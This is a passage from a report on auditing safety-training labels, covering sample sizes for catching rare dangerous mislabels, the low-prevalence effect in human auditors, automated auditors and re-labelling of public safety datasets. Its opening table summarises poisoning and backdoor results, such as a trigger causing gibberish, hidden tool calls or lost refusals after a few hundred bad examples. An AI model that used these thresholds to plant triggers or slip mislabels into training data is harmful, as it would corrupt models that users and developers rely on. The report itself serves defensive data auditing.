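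The tolerance therefore has to come from experiments that used larger or more deliberate doses of bad examples. The table converts the main results into the number of checks that must all come back clean to keep the consumer's risk at 5 per cent. The third column assumes that damage depends on the share of bad examples, and the last column assumes that it depends on their number.

| Damage observed | Bad examples | Checks if the share matters | Checks in a million if the number matters |
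|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers after wrong health advice | 1,500 of 6,000 | 11 | 2,000 |
| Hidden tool calls | 750 to 1,000 | – | 3,000 to 4,000 |
| Gibberish after a trigger | 250 | – | 11,900 |
| Lower honesty after bad medical advice | about 200 of 10,000 | 149 | 14,900 |
| Loss of refusals, no correct refusals in the data | 100 | – | 29,500 |
| Switch of language after a trigger | 50 to 90 | – | 32,700 to 58,200 |

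The small numbers in the third column are a poor basis for an audit because they come from datasets of a single size and standard questions can miss the damage. A tolerance count between 100 and 250 has better support, at least for mislabels that share a topic or an excuse, and requires checking between 1.2 and 3 per cent of a large lot. That count is probably stricter than necessary for isolated mislabels among many correct refusals.

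The count also applies to all of the model's training data combined. If the million labels arrive as ten lots and each may contain 249 dangerous mislabels, the model could train on almost 2,500 of them. To keep the total below 250, the buyer has to either treat the ten lots as one or hold each lot to a limit of 25, which means checking about 11 per cent of each.

Guard models need separate experiments because all the models in the table generate text, while a guard model only learns to separate safe from unsafe content. A few wrong labels near the boundary might harm a guard model more than the same number would harm a chat model, or correctly labelled examples nearby might outweigh them.

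## Experiments on how reliably auditors catch rare errors

For a tolerance count between 100 and 250, checking 1.2 to 3 per cent of a large lot is enough only if the auditors recognise every dangerous mislabel they read. Auditors get tired, skim, and believe some of the excuses that fooled the annotators, so the sample size also depends on the auditors' sensitivity, s.

### Sample sizes for imperfect auditors

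A random check now finds a dangerous mislabel only if the label drawn is one, which has probability p, and the auditor also recognises it, which has probability s. The chance that n checks all come back clean is (1 − ps)^n. For a consumer's risk of 5 per cent, this gives

n ≈ 3/(ps)

At a tolerance rate of 0.01 per cent, auditors who catch every dangerous mislabel need about 30,000 clean checks, while auditors who catch 60 per cent of them need about 50,000.

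If the limit is a tolerance count, D, each mislabel is in the sample with probability f, the sampling fraction, so it escapes with probability 1 − fs. All D escape with probability (1 − fs)^D, and setting this equal to β gives

f = (1 − β^(1/D))/s

| Tolerance count | s = 100% | s = 80% | s = 60% | s = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 79% | impossible | impossible |
| 10 | 26% | 32% | 43% | 86% |
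| 100 | 3.0% | 3.7% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 4.0% |

A larger sample can make up for low sensitivity only until it includes the whole lot. For three mislabels and a sensitivity of 60 per cent, the formula gives a sampling fraction of 105 per cent, which is impossible. Auditors who read the whole lot would still miss all three mislabels with probability 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent, which is above the 5 per cent limit. Even when they read everything, auditors need a sensitivity of at least 78 per cent for a tolerance count of two and 95 per cent for a count of one.

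### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7 per cent of targets when 50 per cent of images contained one, and 30 per cent of targets when only 1 per cent of images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

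The effect also appears when people watch for road hazards. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed drivers dashboard-camera clips, each a third of a second long, and asked whether they had seen a hazard. Each driver did one session in which hazards were common and another in which they were rare. The experiments differed in what feedback drivers got after each answer and in how rare the hazards were.

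| Version of the task | Missed when common | Missed when rare |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after every clip (50% or 4% hazards) | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| Feedback, with a chance to correct the answer (50% or 4%) | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Feedback only after a missed hazard (50% or 4%) | 16.1% | 25.6% |
| No feedback on single clips (50% or 4%) | 23.6% | 26.6% |
| Feedback after every clip (10% or 1%) | 36.6% | 56.9% |

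*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many misses to hasty responses. The researchers tested this objection by letting drivers correct their answers, and found that haste explained little of the effect. In the last experiment, they warned half the drivers that people often miss rare events, but the warning made no significant difference. Each driver saw only five hazards in the 1 per cent session, so the 56.9 per cent figure is fairly imprecise.

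The drivers could still tell hazards from ordinary traffic about as well as before, but they wanted stronger evidence to report one. In the first experiment, their false alarms fell from 8.6 to 1.4 per cent as their misses rose. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. Rarity reliably raised the threshold for reporting a target, but had no consistent effect on how well people distinguished targets from other things. The small studies tended to report the largest shifts, so some weaker results may have gone unpublished.

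Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1 per cent of the scans the radiologists read showed cancer, and they missed 30 per cent of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in a laboratory, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12 per cent. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were spotted by all six in the laboratory. The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways, but radiologists probably try harder with real patients, which would reduce misses in the clinic.

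Searchers miss the rarest items most often. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players detected 92 per cent of appearances for items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent for the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Because detection depended on how often each kind of item appeared, an auditor who regularly finds ordinary labelling errors may still overlook a single mislabelled poison recipe.

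Not every experiment finds the effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. In the road experiments, the effect almost vanished when drivers weren't told after each clip whether they were right, and Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in studies with such feedback. Data auditors seldom get this feedback, so laboratory results may overstate how much rarity increases their misses. But radiologists also don't learn straight away whether a scan they passed contained a cancer, and they still missed far more in the clinic.

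### From images to text

People in these experiments miss more targets because they stop searching sooner and demand more evidence before they call something a target. Stopping sooner is a problem for text only if auditors skim, which is likely with long conversations. Demanding more evidence could affect any yes-or-no judgement, including whether a chemistry answer is dangerous.

The closest test on text, *Hacking The Human*, used emails. It treats the prevalence effect as a possible form of cyberattack, in which automated filters remove most malicious messages and a person has to catch the few that remain. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up only 1 per cent of the messages. No published experiment appears to have measured this effect in people who check safety labels or moderate content.

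Auditors can therefore reasonably be expected to miss more when dangerous mislabels are rare, but nobody knows how much more. The more they miss, the more checks the audit needs. With a tolerance count of 100 in a lot of a million, perfect auditors need 29,500 checks. Auditors who missed as much as the drivers did at 1 per cent would need about 68,000, and auditors who did only as well as the game's players on the rarest items would need about 109,000.

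### False alarms

Auditors also flag labels that are correct. Suppose a lot of a million labels contains 100 dangerous mislabels, and the auditors have a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate, a, of 1 per cent. If they read everything, they flag 90 of the mislabels and 9,999 of the 999,900 other labels. Only 0.9 per cent of their flags are right. In general, the share of flags that are right is

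ps/(ps + (1 − p)a)

For half the flags to be right at this rarity, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 11,000.

The same arithmetic applies to a sample. At a tolerance rate of 0.01 per cent, these auditors need about 33,300 checks, which produce around 333 false alarms. If the buyer rejected a lot because of a single flag, practically every lot would fail, including those with no mislabels, so someone has to review the flags first.

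Reviewers can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real mislabel. If they recognise 90 per cent of the real mislabels they review, the audit's overall sensitivity is 81 per cent, and the buyer needs about 37,000 checks. Only one in 112 flags they review is correct, so they face almost the same rarity as the drivers in the last road experiment.

AI classifiers have similar difficulties with text. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 could catch a large share of hateful tweets only if most of the tweets it flagged were harmless. Among the half per cent of tweets that the classifiers rated most hateful, 38 per cent on average were merely offensive, meaning they contained swearing or aggression but didn't target a protected group. The classifiers were still useful for deciding what human reviewers should read first.

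### What reduces misses

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets in 2007, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only one worked, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. It interrupted the search with short bursts in which half the images contained a target and people were told after each image whether they were right. During the rest of the task, targets appeared in 2 per cent of images and people got no feedback, but they missed targets no more often than in the bursts. They also raised more false alarms.

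Known targets can also be mixed into the work. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among Ls, where one display in ten contained a T. Adding 50 displays with a known T to 250 ordinary ones helped them find more of the other Ts, and false alarms stayed rare. But when students looked for both T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the added displays. This suggests that planting weapons recipes in a safety dataset might do little to help auditors notice instructions for fraud.

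In a similar test, Chen and Howe (2016, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*) used artificial images with simulated tumours. Adding known targets raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 per cent. In their more realistic experiment, people found more of the original targets but also raised more false alarms, and didn't become clearly better at telling images with a target from those without. Chen and Howe concluded that the method wasn't worth a clinical trial.

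A buyer of labels might reasonably want auditors to flag items more readily, because a false alarm only leads to a second look. Suppose auditors had the error rates of the drivers in the first road experiment, and the tolerance rate is 0.01 per cent. With the cautious threshold people use for rare hazards, the audit takes 49,700 checks and about 700 second looks. With the threshold they use for common hazards, it takes 36,600 checks and 3,150 second looks, which is a fifth less work if both kinds of look take equally long. The lower threshold saves work unless a second look takes more than five times as long as a first one. This assumes that the second look is always right, so the buyer should give it to the best people available.

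### Measuring sensitivity with planted errors

The buyer can measure sensitivity by planting dangerous mislabels in the auditors' work and counting how many they find. If sensitivity were 95 per cent, the auditors would find 59 out of 59 with probability 0.95^59, or 4.8 per cent, and if it were lower, they would do so even less often. Finding all 59 therefore supports the claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that sensitivity is at least 95 per cent. If the auditors miss one, the buyer needs 93 planted errors in total to support the same claim. Finding 29 out of 29 is enough to support a sensitivity of at least 90 per cent at the same confidence level.

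This measurement doesn't add to the consumer's risk if the buyer accepts a lot only when the auditors find all 59 planted errors and no real ones. Auditors whose sensitivity is below 95 per cent have less than a 5 per cent chance of finding all 59. If their sensitivity is at least 95 per cent, a sample size of 3/(0.95p) keeps the chance that they find no real errors in a bad lot at 5 per cent or less.

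Becker and colleagues describe an airport security system, mandatory in many countries, that projects fictitious guns and explosives into X-ray images of travellers' bags. Screeners are told at once when they have found one, and must retrain if their monthly results fall below a standard. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could similarly plant images of known cancers to check their radiologists.

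Planting errors also changes the sensitivity being measured. Fifty-nine errors among 30,000 labels is a rate of 0.2 per cent, twenty times the tolerance rate of 0.01 per cent, so the auditors come across dangerous mislabels far more often than they otherwise would. Their sensitivity may fall if the buyer measures it and then stops planting errors. Planting errors in every audit makes more sense, provided the auditors can't recognise them as tests.

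A bigger concern is that planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. The buyer can plant only mislabels that somebody has already recognised, while the real ones have got past an annotator and often a reviewer. *What makes phishing emails hard for humans to detect?* found that people were worst at spotting the fraudulent emails that most resembled legitimate ones. If auditors recognise 95 per cent of blatant mislabels but only 20 per cent of those where the text claims an educational purpose, and the real mislabels are half of each kind, their overall sensitivity is 57.5 per cent. A buyer who planted only blatant errors would estimate it at 95 per cent and check about 31,500 labels when 52,000 were needed.

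Evans and colleagues dealt with this partly by including mammograms that radiologists had originally passed as healthy, although a cancer was visible in retrospect. A buyer can likewise plant mislabels that earlier audits missed and that were found later. Some of the hardest mislabels will never be found, so even this test may be too easy.

### Two auditors for each label

If two auditors with sensitivity s read a label independently, both miss a dangerous mislabel with probability (1 − s)². Two auditors who each have a sensitivity of 60 per cent together catch 84 per cent of dangerous mislabels.

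For a random sample from a large lot, however, the buyer gets more from checking new labels than from checking the same ones again. With 10,000 readings, these auditors could check 10,000 labels once, which is as good as perfect auditors checking 6,000, or 5,000 labels twice, which is as good as perfect auditors checking 4,200. Double reading is worthwhile when there are no more labels to check, as with the tolerance count of three. If the auditors read the whole lot once and a random 13 per cent of it again, the chance that they overlook all three mislabels falls from 6.4 to 5 per cent.

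These calculations assume that the two auditors miss errors independently. Suppose instead that 40 of 100 dangerous mislabels come with a justification that fools every auditor, and that each auditor independently catches 90 per cent of the other 60. Each auditor then has a sensitivity of 54 per cent. Two fully independent auditors with that sensitivity would together catch 79 per cent of the mislabels, but these two catch 59 per cent, and adding more auditors can never raise the figure above 60.

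The overlap between the two auditors' findings can also hide the problem. If their errors were independent, the share of one auditor's findings that the other also caught would be a good estimate of the second auditor's sensitivity. Here that share is 90 per cent, which is too high an estimate because it leaves out the 40 mislabels that neither auditor can see.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether a second search catches what the first missed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect and another, by Wolfe and colleagues, in which it didn't. In the Wolfe study, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes a test in which people saw the same displays twice. When all the targets were clear, people made an error both times in 4.8 per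 cent of displays, about what chance would predict. When one target was faint, the figure was 17.8 per cent, more than chance would predict. *Errors in visual search* likewise reports that misses of clear targets were almost random, while people missed some of the faint ones repeatedly.

A well-disguised recipe is more like a faint target than a clear one, so the second auditor is more useful if they have different training or instructions from the first. For example, the second auditor could be a chemist who judges what a reader could make from the answer. Replacing one person with an AI model may help for the same reason, but two AI models may share weaknesses. Gao and colleagues note that the errors of different language models are often highly correlated.

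### Automated auditors

AI models can cheaply reread an entire batch of examples, and researchers have recently tested several ways to use them. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) presents the label-swap audit, which looks for errors in the data a model has already trained on. For each example, the audit calculates which of the model's parameters would change most if the model trained on that example again. The pattern of changes is usually similar for examples with the same true label. The audit then swaps the example's label for the closest alternative and flags the example if the pattern fits the new label better.

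The method Li and colleagues tested works even after a model has memorised its wrong labels, when simpler methods, such as looking for labels to which the model assigns a low probability, mostly fail. Across the settings they tried, it found 31 to 72 per cent of the wrong labels, and 94 to 98 per cent of the labels it flagged were wrong. Auditing 5,000 images took less than half a minute.

Those accurate flags came from datasets with many errors. On datasets with no wrong labels, the audit still flagged up to 1 per cent of the examples, and 0.2 per cent in one of the better cases. If it had the same error rates on a million labels with 100 dangerous mislabels, it would find at most 72 of them and raise 2,000 to 10,000 false alarms. Between 0.7 and 3.5 per cent of its flags would be right, compared with more than 94 per cent on the datasets with many errors. Reviewing 2,000 flags takes about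 70 hours, which could be worthwhile to remove most of the mislabels, but the number of flags would not be a useful estimate of how many mislabels there were.

The audit also tends to miss errors that people find confusing. In one image collection, it found 54 per cent of the wrong labels that named a very different kind of object, but only 28 per cent of those that named a similar one. Dangerous answers that look like warnings or homework would probably be harder to catch too.

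A more familiar approach is to have a language model judge each example. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, October 2026) compares this with direct human auditing for estimating how often a model answers multiple-choice questions correctly. People can either check a sample of the answers themselves or use their time to measure the error rates of an AI judge, which then checks far more answers.

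Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers, which gave 56 pairs. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult text questions, the judge reduced the number of human labels needed to estimate accuracy in only six pairs. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, it did so in none. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers to the text questions, but using those judgements to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy would have taken four times as many human labels as checking answers directly. GPT-5.5 was usually right, so a judge could score well by accepting most of its answers, including the wrong ones. As a judge on MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 accepted 40 per cent of the wrong answers, a sensitivity of 60 per cent.

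The same method is far worse when errors are rare. If an AI judge flags a share r of all labels, the rate of dangerous mislabels is

p = (r − a)/(s − a)

An AI judge with 90 per cent sensitivity and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate flags 1.0089 per cent of a lot with one mislabel in 10,000, and 1 per cent of a perfect lot. The buyer could tell the two lots apart only by knowing the false-alarm rate almost exactly. Under the formula of Choi and colleagues, an estimate with a standard error of 30 mislabels in a million would require about 14 million human labels, compared with roughly 100,000 for direct random checking. An AI judge is therefore much more useful for finding mislabels, with people reviewing its flags, than for estimating how many there are.

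Nobody seems to have tested any of these auditors, human or automated, at one error in 10,000. The least noisy of the flawed datasets that Li and colleagues used had 5.1 per cent wrong labels. The rarest items in the game came closest, but the cutoff of 0.15 per cent is fifteen times that rate. In such a test, human auditors would have to read about 590,000 labels to come across 59 dangerous mislabels at their natural rate, which would take one expert roughly ten years at two minutes per label.

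Sensitivity is cheaper to measure for an AI judge that reads each label separately, because its verdict on one label doesn't depend on how rare the others are. The buyer can test the judge on a few hundred known dangerous mislabels in one batch, and measure its false-alarm rate on labels that experts have checked. But somebody had to recognise those known mislabels, so the judge may do worse on mislabels that nobody has recognised.

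## What re-labelling of published safety datasets has found

Several research teams have re-labelled parts of public safety datasets. People who checked random samples disagreed with about one label in ten. But that figure counts disagreements about insults and pranks together with disagreements about requests involving poison, and none of the audits described here could have shown that dangerous mislabels are rarer than one in 10,000.

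The audits count all harmful text labelled "safe", both mild and dangerous. An upper bound on the whole group therefore also applies to the dangerous mislabels, though it is usually very loose for them. How tight the bound can be depends largely on how the team chose the items to check.

### Labels that differ from their neighbours

In an early broad study, Zhu and colleagues checked eleven sets of labels for errors. Seven came from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments, and four from conversations with AI assistants in Anthropic's Harmless and Red Team data and Peking University's BeaverTails and SafeRLHF. Their program turns each text into a list of numbers and finds its neighbours, the texts with the most similar numbers, which it assumes should have the same label. It estimates how many labels are wrong from how often neighbours' labels disagree, then flags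 the labels that fit their neighbours worst. It flagged 6.16 per cent of labels on average, ranging from 2.22 per cent for "obscene" in Civil Comments to 15.11 per cent in the Harmless data.

People checked only a small part of the data. For the toxicity labels in Civil Comments, in-house annotators re-read 1,000 comments that the program had flagged and 1,000 random comments that it had not. The last column shows their findings scaled up to the whole collection.

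| | Share of all comments | Wrong labels per 1,000 checked | Wrong labels in two million comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.8% | 415 | 40,000 |
| Not flagged | 95.2% | 189 | 360,000 |

Zhu and colleagues report that the program detected 69 per cent of the errors in their test, because 415 of the 604 errors were among the flagged comments. Flagged comments made up half of the test but less than a twentieth of the collection, so the program would catch only about 10 per cent of the errors in the whole collection.

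Of the 415 confirmed errors, 342 were toxic comments labelled "non-toxic". The study doesn't give the direction of the 189 errors among unflagged comments. About 86 per cent of the comments are labelled "non-toxic", so at most about 140 of the 1,000 unflagged comments could have been wrongly labelled "toxic". At least 50 or so of the 189 errors must therefore have been toxic comments labelled "non-toxic". Such errors make up an estimated 6 to 20 per cent of the collection, with a 95 per cent upper bound of about 22 per cent.

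Comparing neighbours is a poor way to find mislabels with a shared cause. If every recipe with a classroom excuse is wrongly labelled "safe", the neighbours' labels all match and the program finds no mismatch to flag. The method can also fail when two requests use nearly the same words for different purposes, because their correct labels differ.

In a second check, a person re-labelled 200 random items from each of three datasets after reading explanations from two versions of ChatGPT. They found about 9 per cent of the labels wrong in Civil Comments, 11 per cent in BeaverTails and 8 per cent in SafeRLHF. Even if every error were a harmful item labelled "safe", the upper bounds on the rate of such errors would be between 13 and 15 per cent.

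The two checks of Civil Comments contradict each other. The in-house annotators' results imply that about 20 per cent of toxicity labels are wrong, more than twice the rate in the second check. These annotators also judged 585 of the 1,000 flagged labels correct, so changing every flagged label would have added more errors than it fixed. In the second check, the same changes cut the error rate from 9 to 5 per cent. ChatGPT's explanations may have influenced the person who did the second check. Whatever the reason, an error rate for something like toxicity depends heavily on who checks the labels.

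### Difficult prompts and disputed labels

*Paved with True Intents* looked for errors among prompts that classifiers found difficult. The researchers trained three small classifiers on a tenth of the English training prompts in WildGuardMix and ran them on the rest. They kept the prompts that the classifiers rated, on average, as 35 to 65 per cent likely to be harmful. About 70 per cent of these were adversarial, written to get past a model's safeguards, often by hiding the request in a story or role-play. Six university students then judged 1,275 prompts without seeing the original labels, typically spending about a minute on each.

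The students relabelled 15.2 per cent of the prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3 per cent from harmful to safe. They relabelled 18.7 per cent of the adversarial prompts from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0 per cent of the others. The paper suggests that adversarial wording hid harmful intent from automated labellers more than from people.

Much of the difference between the new and original labels is ordinary disagreement. On prompts that more than one student judged, their agreement was 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they used the two labels about equally often, two students disagreed on roughly 22 per cent of prompts, not far below the 27.5 per cent on which the new and original labels differed. Some of the changes seem to have been improvements, because a classifier trained on the new labels scored 0.811 on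 other datasets, against 0.800 with the original labels.

The audit supports an upper bound of about 17 per cent on harmful prompts labelled "safe", but only among prompts that were difficult for the classifiers. It gives no bound for WildGuardMix as a whole, because a disguised recipe that all three classifiers confidently rated harmless would never have reached the students.

For *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on its guard model, Astroware AI compared the model's verdicts with the labels in public English benchmarks. It used its own written policy to review 1,420 cases where the two differed, and judged the benchmark wrong in 731 and the model wrong in 648, leaving 41 undecided.

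The benchmark was wrong in 77 per cent of disputes where it labelled a prompt "harmful" and the model labelled it "safe", but in only 3 per cent of disputes where the labels were reversed. The prompts wrongly labelled "harmful" included requests for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you" and for a plan for world domination. These percentages imply about 930 disputes of the first kind and 490 of the second, so the review found only about 15 harmful prompts labelled "safe".

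Those 15 or so cases may matter more than the other 716. According to the report, they included workable attack instructions inside a fictional story, much like the recipe with a classroom excuse. But the company judged its own model's mistakes by its own policy, and it reviewed only cases where the model and a benchmark disagreed. Nobody looked at a recipe that both called safe, so the review gives no upper bound on dangerous mislabels.

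### Checks of every item

In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) used an AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to re-label every item in their data, so they did not have to choose which items to check. They work at FutureAGI, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems. They had collected 48,218 texts and 17,004 images covering toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model). Gemini's labels differed from about 21 per cent of the original text labels and 20 per cent of the image labels.

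Gemini changed the labels of 9,738 texts from harmful to safe and only 341 from safe to harmful. The team attributes many of the original errors to keyword-based labelling. Judging by the final counts, more than a third of the texts now labelled "safe" were originally labelled harmful.

This kind of cleaning can create the errors it is meant to remove. If more than 3.5 per cent of the 9,738 changes to "safe" were wrong, Gemini added more harmful texts labelled "safe" than the 341 it corrected. Avinash and colleagues checked samples of the changes but don't give the sample sizes. About 85 random checks without an error would have ruled out a rate of 3.5 per cent. Ruling out five dangerous mislabels among the changes would have taken about 4,400 checks.

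The team relabelled the images more cautiously, allowing changes only from safe to harmful. It kept every original "harmful" label, including 2,104 where Gemini's label differed. This rule leaves some safe images labelled harmful, but the cleaning can't newly mislabel a harmful image as safe.

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a human check of a complete dataset of 1,000 records, which show AI agents carrying out tasks with tools such as databases and messaging services. AI models generated the records, half of them meant to be safe and half unsafe, and filtered out implausible ones. Five of the researchers, all graduate students who work on agent safety, then did the checking. Two reviewed each record independently, and a third settled any disagreement.

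The reviewers changed only five verdicts, four from unsafe to safe and one from safe to unsafe. This error rate of 0.5 per cent is far below those in the other audits, probably in part because each record was planned as safe or unsafe from the start. The reviewers also saw the existing label and checked whether the record supported it, while the students who re-labelled WildGuardMix saw no label.

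ATBench's more detailed labels suggest that seeing an existing label makes reviewers less likely to disagree with it. For each unsafe record, these labels name the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the kind of harm. The reviewers changed 13 per cent of the labels for the way the agent failed. When three other students independently labelled 50 of the unsafe records, they disagreed with the corrected versions of these labels 33 per cent of the time. The study doesn't report a similar test for the safe or unsafe verdicts.

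The reviewers read every record, so the only uncertainty is what they missed. They corrected one unsafe record labelled "safe". If each pair of reviewers had an 80 per cent chance of catching such a record, and the dataset had contained four, they would have found one or none only about 3 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent upper bound is therefore three in the original dataset, which leaves at most two after the correction.

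### Labels that answer the wrong question

In preference data, a correct label often doesn't mean what the developer needs it to mean, though all these checks assume it does. Chehbouni and colleagues audited Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data by hand and with automated tools, and trained models on it to see the effects. They traced some of the harm to the dataset's concept of harmlessness, as well as to poor data quality, and found that models could behave more safely towards some demographic groups than others.

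Zhu and colleagues had the same problem when they split each pair in the Harmless data into separate conversations and labelled the less harmful one "harmless". Their program estimated that the labels were about as informative as coin flips. This was because both answers in a pair could be harmful, not because the annotators had guessed. When the team kept the pairs together and asked only which answer was more harmful, the program flagged 5.4 per cent of them instead of 15.11 per cent.

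*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* measured the mismatch by using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge each answer separately. The goal was to find pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one.

| | PKU-SafeRLHF | Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs judged | 43,452 | 49,388 |
| Preferred answer unsafe | 82.2% | 6.6% |
| Rejected answer safe | 2.1% | 87.2% |
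| Pairs kept | 6,962 | 3,969 |

In PKU-SafeRLHF, the preferred answer is only the safer of the two. In Anthropic's data, according to the paper, the rejected answer is often only less helpful. In one pair, a user asks for a US senator's home address. The preferred answer is "Sure, what's your question?", and the rejected one is a polite refusal.

The paper also attributes the licence-plate exchange described in the first section to PKU-SafeRLHF. This is probably a mistake, because Zhu and colleagues list the same pair of answers as coming from Anthropic's Harmless data.

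GPT-4o-mini's errors could explain much of the 6.6 per cent figure but not the 82.2 per cent figure, since its labels differed from human annotators' labels on 7 per cent of responses in a separate test.

A larger sample can't correct an error of this kind. Auditors who ask which of two answers is safer can check all 43,452 pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF and find almost nothing wrong. Two random pairs are enough to reveal the problem with more than 95 per cent probability if the auditors ask whether the preferred answer is safe, because the chance that both preferred answers are safe is 0.178², or about 3 per cent. Before deciding how many labels to check, a buyer should make sure that the auditors' question matches how the developer will use the label.

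Filtering the pairs helps, but the filter's mistakes make up a large share of the pairs that remain. If GPT-4o-mini failed to recognise one in 100 of the unsafe preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF, about 350 would pass the filter, or 5 per cent of the 6,962 pairs kept. Those 350 would exceed the tolerance count of 100 to 250 suggested by the training experiments, although many would be only mildly harmful.

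### Recording how a label was made

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) proposes storing the decisions behind each preference label. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B assigns the prompt one of ten topics and answers nine yes-or-no questions about the prompt and each of two responses, rather than choosing between the responses directly. For example, it records whether the prompt asks for a specific method and whether the response is a refusal.

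Eight fixed rules then turn these attributes into a verdict on each answer. From best to worst, the verdicts are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. The answer with the better verdict becomes the preferred one. If both answers get the same verdict, or no rule applies to one of them, the pair gets no label.

This deals with part of the problem in PKU-SafeRLHF. "Harmful compliance" is the lowest verdict, so an answer that receives it is never preferred, and a pair is left out if both answers receive it.

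The rules also cover requests that claim an educational purpose. Suppose the prompt asks how to make a poisonous gas for a safety lesson, and one answer gives the recipe while the other refuses. The safety lesson counts as educational framing, but under the rules framing can't justify a request for a method or steps. The table shows the outcome when the model interprets the request correctly and when it doesn't.

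| Does the prompt ask for a method or steps? | Verdict on the recipe | Verdict on the refusal | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (correct) | Harmful compliance | Justified refusal | Refusal |
| No (misread) | Helpful compliance | Unjustified refusal | Recipe |

In both cases an auditor can recompute the label exactly from the stored attributes and rules, without running the AI model again. Lyu and Rahmani also used a logic solver to prove that rules with different verdicts can never apply to the same answer. Neither check would reveal the misreading in the second row. They say that a reproducible label can still rest on wrong attributes.

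A single misreading can also affect several labels, because the system reads each prompt once and uses the result for every answer to it. In a test on 200 prompts, the model failed to produce usable attributes for eight, all harmful prompts about self-harm. Those prompts would get no labels, which avoids mislabels but leaves a gap in a subject where training data matters.

After Lyu and Rahmani trained a model on 465 pairs labelled in this way, it refused 40.8 per cent of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, down from 45.2 per cent, and 85.0 per cent of toxic prompts, down from 86.1 per cent. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that recording the derivations makes a model safer.

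The records could still make an audit more efficient. A buyer could list every pair in which the preferred answer gives information on a sensitive topic, and have experts check those first. If the experts found a misread prompt, they could search for others with the same combination of attributes. But a nerve-agent recipe that the model had filed under a harmless topic wouldn't be on the list, so a guarantee that covers such cases still needs as many random checks as before.

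### What the audits can bound

The table lists the error counts and the upper bounds they support. Unless otherwise noted, the bounds assume that the checkers recognised every harmful item they read.

| Data | Items checked | Checked by | Harmful labelled safe | Safe labelled harmful | 95% upper bound on dangerous mislabels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (toxicity) | 1,000 flagged, 1,000 unflagged | In-house annotators | 6–20% | 0.4–14% | 22% |
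| Civil Comments, BeaverTails, SafeRLHF | 200 random items from each | A person with ChatGPT's explanations | 8–11%, both directions together | – | 13–15% |
| WildGuardMix | 1,275 difficult prompts | Six students | 15.2% | 12.3% | 17% of difficult prompts, none for the dataset |
| Benchmarks for guard models | 1,420 disputed labels | The maker of HaloGuard | about 15 items | about 716 items | None |
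| Protect, texts | All 48,218 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.7% | 20.2% | 0.7% if Gemini missed none |
| Protect, images | All 17,004 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.0% | 12.4% | 8.0% if Gemini missed none |
| ATBench | All 1,000 | Two reviewers per record | 1 item | 4 items | 0.3% if reviewers caught 80% |

The audits disagree on which kind of labelling error is more common. Gemini and the HaloGuard paper mostly found harmless text labelled "harmful", while the students who re-labelled WildGuardMix more often found the reverse. The choice of items and the strictness of each policy probably explain much of the difference, so a buyer can't assume that errors in a new dataset will mostly be false alarms.

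None of these counts separates mislabels by severity. The WildGuardMix students used a four-point scale from "Completely Safe" to "Completely Harmful", but it measured their certainty. They marked a request for an insult about someone's hairy back "Completely Harmful", the highest rating that a request for a nerve agent could receive. ATBench records the kind of harm but not its severity. Its unsafe records include an agent wasting money on unnecessary email checks and an agent overlooking a hidden change to a car's collision-avoidance system.

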